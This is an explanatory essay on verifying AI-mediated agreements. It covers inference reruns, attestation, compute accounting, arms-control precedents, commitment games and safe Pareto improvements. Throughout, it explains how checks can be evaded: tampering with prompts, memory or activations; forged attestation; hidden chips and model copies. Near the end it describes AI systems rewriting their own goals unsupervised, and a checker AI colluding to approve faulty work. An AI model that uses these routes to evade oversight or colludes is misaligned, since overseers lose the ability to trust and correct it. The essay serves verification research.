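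When a model gives different replies to the same input, *LLM-42* (2026) traces the differences to software that adds numbers in whatever order is fastest for the current number of requests. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues mention a model that produced 80 different replies to one input in 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most probable token.

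Karvonen and colleagues address this by fixing the other source of variation. Many systems score each candidate token, add a random number to each score, and choose the token with the highest total. If A and B agree in advance on a seed, the starting value from which the computer generates these numbers, A can reproduce them exactly. If A calculates totals of 5.30 for "half", 5.29 for "all" and 0.80 for "none", rounding could explain why B's reply contains "all", but "none" would mean something else is wrong.

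In the researchers' tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. The researchers then tried to detect a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits to save memory. When they compared 300 tokens from the rounded model with 300 from the correct one, the rounded model scored as more suspicious over 99.9 percent of the time. With compressed records of the activations, two tokens were enough.

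This also takes much less computing power than a cryptographic proof. A model can process a finished text three to five times faster than it can write one, so A needs less computing power than B used. However, A must copy B's sampling procedure exactly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of software that skips the random draw when there is only one token to choose from. If B's software skips the draw and A's doesn't, all of A's later random numbers will be out of step with B's.

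The high detection rates apply to changes that constantly affect a model's output. If B makes a million decisions and falsifies one, an inspector who reruns a random 1 percent of them has a 1 percent chance of catching it. So A has to rerun every decision that matters, and do so before B acts.

Without a shared seed, A could only compare B's replies statistically with a reference model's. Karvonen and colleagues describe a test by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that ranks one reply from a service among about 100 from a reference copy of the model, by how likely the reference model was to produce each. If the two models are the same, the service's reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The test could reveal that a service regularly uses the wrong model. But a substitute that behaves like the original until the day of the breach would pass, and Song notes that even ordinary substitution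 can't be detected from the text alone if it is rare enough.

### Prompts, memory and tools

Suppose A has verified that the inspected weights produced B's latest decision, which was to keep the whole pie. A model with these weights does share with anyone who hasn't attacked. But B had added a line to the model's hidden instructions: "A attacked our border this morning." The hash matches and the proof is valid, because the model does respond to that input by keeping the whole pie.

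An AI agent includes scaffolding as well as weights. The scaffolding is the ordinary program that gives the model its instructions, stores its notes and carries out its requests. B could plant the false attack in the agent's memory, or in the results of a news search the agent runs. B could also load an adapter, a small extra set of weights that changes the model's behavior while the original weights stay the same. Or B could change the activations while the model runs, as Anthropic's researchers did when they suppressed Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests.

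A full proof of the computation would expose an adapter or altered activations, since B would have deviated from the agreed calculation. The false input is harder to catch because the calculation itself is correct. In Song's system, the provider commits to the weights, hidden instructions, tool templates and sampling rule. The system also links each reply to a record of the earlier conversation, so the provider can't quietly rewrite the history. But Song doesn't try to establish whether external tool results are true.

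The agent therefore needs information that B can't fake, such as signed messages from A or from sensors that both sides trust. Smart contracts have the same difficulty with reports from outside the ledger.

Useful agents also change over time. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a training run used the committed data and weights at every step. If B updates its model, it could use such a proof to show that the new weights came from the old ones through an agreed procedure. A would still have to inspect the new model to learn what it does.

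### What attestation adds

A can use a proof or a rerun to check a decision that B's machines have already made. A also wants some assurance about what those machines will run later. The usual tool for this is attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which software it has loaded.

1. The chip maker gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate that lets anyone check signatures made with it.
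2. When the machine starts, a security processor inside the chip hashes the software as it loads. The software can then hash the weights before using them.
3. A sends the chip a random number that A has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the hash and A's number. B can't substitute an old report, because it wouldn't contain the right number.
5. A checks the signature against the certificate and compares the hash with that of the software it inspected.

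The chip also encrypts the program's memory, so that whoever operates the machine can't read or change it from outside.

The report shows only what the chip has currently loaded, and B can restart the machine with different software a minute later. A would notice, because the next report would show a different hash or wouldn't arrive, but by next year A won't be able to do anything with that information.

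Attestation helps more if the machine holds something that B needs. Suppose the software creates the only key to a digital account inside the encrypted memory and never releases that key. If B replaces the software, the key is lost and B can't access the money. As with smart contracts, this doesn't protect grain in a storehouse.

#### When the owner is the adversary

The root of trust is the component or maker that people must trust for an attestation to mean anything. For the technology described in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), it is the chip maker AMD. Users must trust that AMD put no backdoors into its chips, keeps its master keys safe, issues genuine certificates, and wrote firmware for the security processor that has no exploitable flaws.

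The last condition has already failed at least once. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers used software alone to extract the secret that the signatures depend on from the first generation of these processors. Someone with that secret could sign a report about software that the chip isn't running, so A would receive reports about the sharing system that passed every check while B's machine ran something else.

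Physical attacks are a more basic problem. Someone who has the machine and the right equipment can tap the connection between processor and memory, disturb the power supply, or open the chip. *AMD SEV-SNP* acknowledges that such attacks can break the protection. The technology mainly serves customers who rent computers from a cloud company. They needn't trust the company's management software, but they must trust the company not to tamper with the hardware. That trust is sensible when the company has a reputation to protect and little to gain from one customer's secrets.

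In the example, B is the party A has most reason to fear. B also owns the building, can hire the best engineers, and has a year to work on the machine, so attestation alone protects A least against B.

A and B could reduce the risk by keeping the machine somewhere that neither controls alone. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses the related question of how to gain assurance about the data center in which a protected machine runs. The parties could also run the same integer model on two machines, one guarded by each side, and compare the results before acting on them. If B tampered with its own machine, the results would no longer match. Both arrangements restrict what happens inside the machines, but B could still ignore their output.

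#### Is the chip maker now the guarantor?

As Song objects, attestation merely moves trust to the chip vendor, but the vendor does only a small part of a guarantor's work. It helps A check what a machine is running, but doesn't judge whether B broke the agreement, punish B, or protect A.

Both parties may distrust the notary, though. Walter thought a guarantor needed its own interest in upholding the promise, but a chip maker's main interest is selling chips. If the chip maker is based in B's country, B's government might force it to sign false reports. The United States and China would have this problem with almost any supplier of advanced chips.

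The parties could also inspect the supplier by scanning samples of its chips and comparing them with a published design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this comparison among the open research problems. Proofs of computation don't need a trusted chip maker, since anyone can check them on any computer, but they can't keep a machine running the agreed software.

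### A second system next door

Suppose B runs the agreed system faithfully on a protected machine and sends A a valid proof of every decision. B also has a separate system that commands its army. When the agreed system decides to share the pie, the second system sends soldiers to the storehouse.

None of A's checks has failed, but each covers only one computation on one machine. A needs to know something about every computer that B controls, including those A has never heard of. Song notes that a proof in his system shows that the provider has a record of the right computation, whichever chips carried it out. The proof can't rule out that other chips are doing something else.

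The second system might even have the same hash as the inspected one. B could run ten copies of the agreed weights, telling one the truth and convincing the rest that A has attacked.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two steps that fit this problem. Inspectors first check that a state accurately describes its declared uses of AI chips. Then they look for undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centers.

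#### Accounting for compute

In a known data center, they could do this by accounting for compute, much as an auditor checks whether a company's receipts add up to its spending. Suppose B has 1,000 chips and power meters show that all of them ran for a 30-day month, a total of 720,000 chip-hours. B declares a list of jobs. A reruns random parts of the jobs to check that they are genuine, and estimates that the whole list needed 650,000 chip-hours. The other 70,000, almost 10 percent, are unexplained.

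This may be harmless, because real programs rarely use chips at full efficiency. To tell waste from hidden work, A has to know how efficiently B could have run each job and how much power the job should have used. Baker and colleagues list both as open research problems. B could also pad its accounts with jobs that do the same work twice.

However good the accounts are, they can't reveal an individual hidden decision. Solberg's software took 1.86 seconds on one chip to process about 4,000 tokens and write a short reply. A thousand chips provide about 2.6 billion chip-seconds in a month, so deciding to end the agreement could use less than a billionth of the total.

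Training a powerful new model takes far more computing power, as does running thousands of agents at once. Baker and colleagues therefore consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips over several months. B would find it much harder to hide a project of that size in the gaps in its accounts.

This suggests a different use for accounting. If B's growing strength comes mainly from AI, the two could agree to limit how much compute B uses, and A could verify the limit. If the limit kept A's later chance of winning a war at 0.7, the agreement would be self-enforcing, no matter which of B's systems was in charge. A would no longer need to find every copy, only projects large enough to change the balance of power.

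#### Keeping spare chips busy

A could also try to leave B's chips no time for undeclared work. Suppose a chip can do 100 units of work per second, and its declared jobs take 80. A sends it another 20 units of test problems every second and demands the answers within that second. If B diverts 10 of those 20 units to a hidden system, half of the answers will be late. Random matrix multiplications would be suitable test problems because they take much longer to compute than to check.

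A can test memory in a similar way, by filling whatever the declared jobs don't need with random data and repeatedly asking B for parts of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so B would have to delete some of it to make room for a second set of weights.

The method wastes electricity, and it fails if A underestimates the chip. If the chip can do 110 units per second, B has 10 left over. A's equipment would also have to sit close to B's chips, since even a short delay on the line makes a strict deadline meaningless. The test is useless for chips that A doesn't know about. B could have hidden chips answer the test problems while the known ones did the secret work, though this would tie up the hidden chips.

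### Six layers of verification

No single method covers all of this, so Baker and colleagues propose combining six methods in layers. Their working paper, which had not yet been peer reviewed, draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. The table summarises how they describe each layer and how close it is to use.

| Layer | How it works | How close it is to use |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | Some features are already common. Technical problems remain, suppliers may not be trustworthy, and states may have to replace insecure chips |
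| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | States could add some versions to existing chips. The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices measure total use, while reruns check the declared jobs | States could add them to existing data centers, but technical problems remain and the analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
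| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready now. Success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | There are precedents. Success depends on how well people lie |
| Intelligence | States use spies, intercepted signals and cyber operations | There are precedents, and a state can act alone. Other countries can't easily check its findings |

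Baker and colleagues think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. But many of the technologies in the first three rows have yet to be built or tested, and the researchers expect states to be able to get around those layers until there is substantial progress. Only the methods that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

If each layer missed half of all violations and their errors were independent, all six together would miss about 1.6 percent. That would be good enough for the two pies, but not for the high-stakes deal, which has a limit of 1 percent. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a project with few and very loyal staff is harder for whistleblowers, interviewers and spies alike to expose.

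A hidden copy of an existing model is the worst case for all six layers. A secret training project needs thousands of chips and probably a large staff, but B may need only a single rack of machines and two or three people to run a few copies of an existing model.

### Warheads and missile factories

Arms inspectors have faced similar problems. Before they can confirm that a country has dismantled a nuclear warhead, they have to establish that the object in front of them is a real warhead and not a dummy. The country won't let them look inside because the design is secret.

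Researchers have proposed a device that compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead and shows only whether the two match. The reference might also be a dummy, so one solution is to let the inspectors choose it at random from missiles on active duty. A country that had put dummies on those missiles would already have weakened its own defenses.

A can borrow this idea. Instead of accepting a file that B has picked out, A could choose one of the machines that B relies on every day, at a moment B can't predict, and hash what is running there. Running a sham system on that machine would disrupt B's own work. A would still learn only what B is running now, and would miss a system that B intends to use for the first time next year.

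The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles relied on inspectors watching factory exits. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk built the SS-25, a permitted missile with a stage that looked much like part of the banned SS-20. American inspectors lived near the plant for years and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah in the same way. A banned missile leaving either plant had to pass the inspectors, so they didn't need to know what the other side's leaders intended.

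Model weights can leave a building through a cable, so inspectors at the gate would be little help against copies. Chips, like missiles, are physical objects that B can't copy like files, and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. If inspectors counted chips as they left those factories and tracked them to their data centers, it would be much harder for B to build up a large hidden stock. Inspectors would still have to find the chips B had bought before the counting began.

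## What do the parties risk by opening up?

These checks would give A access to B's weights, data centers and chip accounts. An honest B wants to convince A, because without a deal A attacks and B gets 0.2 instead of 0.5. But inspectors checking whether B will share the pie may also learn how strong B is, where it is weak and how little it would settle for.

Suppose the inspection shows A where B's border defenses are thin, which raises A's chance of winning a war this year from 0.8 to 0.9. War is now worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6 to A, more than the 1.5 that B promised, so A attacks even though it knows B is honest. B could prevent this by offering A 1.6 and keeping 0.4. But if the inspection would let A win for certain in a surprise attack without any losses, war would be worth 2 to A, and B would have to give up both pies to avoid it. B would do better to refuse the inspection and fight, which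 is worth 0.2 to B.

### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this problem explains why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their model, one state can arm in secret, and the other can respond by going to war or by arming too. Both would gain from a deal in which the first state doesn't arm and the second gives it better terms in return. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors.

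For the deal to hold, inspection must catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the deal. If every inspection thorough enough to deter cheating also reveals that much, no deal is possible. For the division into 1.5 and 0.5, the inspection can miss roughly four cheats in ten, but it must not raise A's chance of winning above 0.85.

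Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other side could respond. With perfect monitoring, a state that signs a deal is no worse prepared for its rival's arming than it would be without a deal. The result covers deals that forbid whatever would shift the balance of power. In the example of the two pies, B grows stronger whether or not it cheats, so the deal would fail even with perfect monitoring. An agreement to limit B's computing power would fit the model much better.

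Their starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but still obstructed inspections. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. A thorough inspection had to include his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. Koblentz found no evidence for the usual rival explanation, that Iraq wanted Iran to think it still had the weapons.

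Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because factories could quickly switch from civilian planes to bombers. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have learned how little Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worth.

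During the Cold War, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then realised it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after negotiators designed a narrower inspection. The inspection included a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of the permitted ones.

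The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, according to Coe and Vaynman, though the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of it. Officials can also use security as an excuse to resist inspections. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their military had resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

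#### Weights reveal more than a missile factory

The severity of the trade-off depends on what other secrets lie close to the thing inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 agreement with Iran opened reactors and centrifuge plants to close monitoring but not military bases, where inspectors might have learned what to bomb.

Secrets are hard to separate in this way inside a neural network. The weights that determine whether B's system will share the pie may also contain its military skills and everything it learned in training about B's plans. A copy of those weights would also give A the system itself, whereas the inspectors at the missile factories did not get any missiles. A could use the system, retrain it, and search for inputs that make it fail. B could later cancel the agreement but could never be sure of getting every copy back.

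A copy might even help in one respect. If B's growing strength comes from its AI, giving A the same AI could keep A's later chance of winning at 0.7, which would make the deal self-enforcing. But B would have to be confident that the copy wouldn't also raise A's chance of winning this year above 0.85.

### When only one side can read

B may also lose by revealing how little it would accept. Suppose B owns a machine that is worth 100 to A, and A makes a single offer that B can accept or refuse. B's reservation price, the lowest price it would accept, is 40, but A thinks it is equally likely to be 40 or 60. If A offers 60, B certainly accepts and A gains 40. If A offers 40, it gains 60 half the time, for an average of 30. So A offers 60 and B makes a profit of 20. If A knew that B's reservation price was 40, it would offer 40 and B would make no profit.

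If A can read B's reservation price, A offers 40 and B makes no profit. Reading moves 20 from B to A and leaves their combined gain unchanged. In other cases, reading would make a sale possible. If A had thought B's limit was equally likely to be 40 or 80, A would have offered 40 and lost the sale whenever the limit was 80. Reading would save that sale, but A would still take the whole gain.

B can benefit from being read if it knows in advance that A will read it. It could install a program that refuses any price below 95 and that B itself can't change. A reads the program and can do no better than pay 95, so B makes a profit of 55. Being read can therefore help B when it shows A a limit that B has chosen, although it hurts B when it exposes a limit that B already has.

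*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn its move. In the main example, Alice can let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, Alice and the company each earn $25,000. If it is dishonest, the company takes all her savings and the profit, $150,000 in total, so without simulation she doesn't invest.

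The company then shares some of its code, so that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI. In the better of the two kinds of equilibrium, she simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking, and the company cheats 7 percent of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company $25,000. If simulation cost $1,000, she would still simulate the AI five times in six, but the company would cheat only 1 percent of the time.

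Kovařík and colleagues studied games in which distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. They prove that, apart from some games with ties, these games have an equilibrium that is better for both players than any without simulation, provided simulation takes few enough resources. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can benefit only the player who uses it. In some other games, the player who can simulate ends up worse off, because the other player can choose its move knowing that the simulator will adapt to it, as B did by setting a price of 95.

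Simulation can also harm both players. In one example, two partners could found a company that would earn each of them 100. One of them would keep her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Her partner wouldn't risk guessing it, since there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means prison. But if he could simulate her, he would, like the inspectors in Saddam's palaces, learn more than whether he could trust her. He would also learn the password and take the money. She foresees this and refuses to found the company, so each misses out on 100.

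These results assume that the simulation is perfectly accurate and that the simulated player can't tell it from reality.

### Disclosing only to those who are bound

B might be willing to reveal its secrets if A had first bound itself not to exploit them. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, develop this idea with an example in which two countries dispute a territory. A doesn't know whether B's army is weak or strong. If A thinks the army is probably weak, it offers B only a small share of the territory, and B goes to war if its army is strong.

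Such secrecy often breaks down because strong countries show their strength, so everyone assumes that a country that shows nothing is weak. But here B also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assess its army will find out which. A wouldn't attack if it had to guess the place, but would if it knew. So B keeps the inspectors out, and war follows even though B could have proved its strength.

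DiGiovanni and Clifton let each country submit a device that reads the other's device and then determines what to disclose and what to do. B's device follows the rule "If A has submitted the agreed device, show A everything and accept the agreed split. Otherwise, show nothing and punish A." A's device makes the agreed offer and doesn't exploit B's weak point. Because the devices read each other before B discloses anything, A can't learn the weak point and then decide to exploit it.

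They prove a folk theorem for these games. The players can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player, whatever its private information, at least the payoff the others could hold it to without revealing their own secrets. This includes every efficient outcome that meets the condition, so wars caused only by private information become avoidable. In earlier theory, devices that couldn't disclose anything could sustain only outcomes in which no player would gain by lying about its situation, and some games have no efficient outcome of this kind.

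The theorem assumes that disclosures are verifiable, so B can withhold information about its army but can't fake it. The players must also agree on the initial odds and trust a common source of random numbers, and their devices must be binding. A's device therefore has to control everything A could do with B's secret. That is plausible if the secret allows only one attack on one weak point, but much less so if it is a copy of B's weights, which A could use for any purpose for as long as the copy exists.

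DiGiovanni and Clifton also write a program that plays this way without requiring the players' programs to have identical text. It extends Oesterheld's simulator, which sometimes cooperates without checking. If their program skips its checks 1 percent of the time, a player who deviates can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game. But the program will sometimes disclose its secret to a player who hasn't earned it, and B may not accept even a 1 percent chance of losing its weights.

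Checking B's commitment can itself expose the secret, because A has to read B's program and the program may contain it. One solution is to keep the commitment and the secret in separate modules. The other is to have A read the program somewhere that prevents A from taking the secret away.

### One answer from a sealed machine

DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine AI agents that place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code, work out what the devices will do and report only that result. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

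A and B could use a similar method for the pies. They agree on a question, such as whether B's system will share next year, and load B's weights and A's inspection program onto a machine whose attestation both have checked. The program examines the weights, and the machine outputs "yes" or "no" and then erases everything. As with the sensor at the missile factory, A would learn about compliance and very little else. A neutral inspector could also do this job, but Iraq had reason to think its enemies had infiltrated the neutral inspectors.

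Revealing only a single yes-or-no answer protects the weights well. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up about 1.1 trillion bits. Each answer carries at most one bit, so at one answer a day, A would need about three billion years to extract the weights.

Small secrets are much less safe. If B's weak point is in one of two places, a single yes-or-no answer is enough to reveal which. A could secretly write its inspection program to answer "yes" if the weak point is in the north. Seven answers would be enough to find a reservation price among 128 possible values. B should therefore read A's inspection program before allowing it to run, but this would show B how A looks for cheating and help B hide it. The parties also have to limit the number of questions, because each answer can reveal more, and this makes frequent inspections riskier. The machine should also take the same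 time over every answer, because a long delay could reveal something.

An answer without reasons is hard to dispute. If the machine returns a "no", A may attack, and B can't find out what led to that result. Inspectors have accused many innocent models in experiments, so an honest B could reasonably fear the machine as much as it fears A's spies.

### Threats and incompatible demands

A party that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Suppose B threatens to burn both pies unless A lets it have 1.8 of them. A could normally ignore this, because B would be burning its own food. But if B has bound itself to a program that will carry out the threat, and A has read the program, A does best to give in.

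Leskelä thinks threats will often be harder to prove than promises. Verifying a commitment usually takes effort from both sides, and the target of a threat has no reason to help. If the target declines to read the threatener's program, the threatener gains little from having bound itself. She compares the threatener to a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract obliging him to kill his hostages. Simple automatic devices are an exception because anyone can understand them.

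If A has to inspect B to make a deal, A will find it harder to avoid seeing B's threats, because they may be in the same code. A sealed machine would help, since it could confirm that B will share the pie without revealing any threats to A. But B could still commit to a threat without waiting for A to look. Leskelä calls this unwise, but A would still face the threat if B did it anyway.

A could also adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, so that nobody who knew this would gain by threatening A. In the comments on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, one participant replies that the other side may have committed itself earlier, when it expected A to follow a different policy.

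Two parties can also bind themselves to incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing catastrophic conflicts between AI systems, gives the example of two systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may lock in their demands before either sees what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but this would invite the other to demand more, so both may prefer not to make the promise.

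#### Making conflict cheaper

In response, the center is looking for safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, defines these as changes to how the parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The aim is to make conflict less destructive while the parties keep bargaining as if it were still as destructive as before.

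One method is a renegotiation program. Suppose two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50 percent and the other 80 percent, and if they fail to agree, one of them will set off a doomsday device. Each could add a clause that applies only if their demands clash and the other side has the same clause. Under it, both would still try to seize control, but without using the device.

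Another method is to adopt a surrogate goal. Suppose B might threaten to burn A's grain. A instructs its negotiating system to give in to threats against a heap of scrap paper exactly as often as it would give in to threats against the grain. If paper is easier for B to burn, B will threaten the paper instead and get just as much from A. If A refuses to give in, B burns the paper rather than the grain.

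Neither method requires the parties to agree on what is fair or changes what they demand. This is an advantage because the folk theorems leave the choice between deals open. But there may be several safe improvements, and each party may prefer a different one. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a 2024 result that gives conditions under which everyone prefers to use the same improvement and nobody ends up worse off than if they had given in completely. Its researchers still want to relax or better understand some of the result's assumptions.

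Making conflict less harmful also tempts the parties to demand more. A system that would have asked for 60 percent when a clash meant ruin may ask for 80 percent when a clash would do little harm. The other side will therefore take part only if it can tell that the arrangement hasn't raised anyone's demands. The center considers it an open question how to define this condition exactly.

AI systems or their developers might also rule out these methods by mistake. For example, developers might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, no one would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any human. Developers may well refuse, since a system that can rewrite its own goals unsupervised is one of the things they fear most.

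### Deals against a third party

Safe Pareto improvements benefit everyone in the bargain, but outsiders may still lose. Suppose A, B and C divide a pie by majority vote, and A and B agree to take half each. If their promises aren't binding, C can offer B 0.6 to change sides, then A can offer C a better deal, and so on. Because any pair can be broken up, each party has some protection against being shut out. If A and B can read each other and bind themselves, their pact holds and C gets nothing.

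Conditional disclosure can strengthen such a pact. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's construction for more than two players, the players who submitted the agreed devices share their secrets with each other, hide them from anyone who deviates, and jointly punish that player. The construction works the same way whether the group is defending a fair settlement or a cartel.

The third party could be the people who own the systems. A company might have one AI system write software and another check it. If the two could read each other's internals, the checker could approve faulty work in exchange for the same favor later. Duclaux and colleagues worry about this kind of collusion. The company therefore has a reason to keep its systems from reading each other, but A and B can't make peace unless they read each other.
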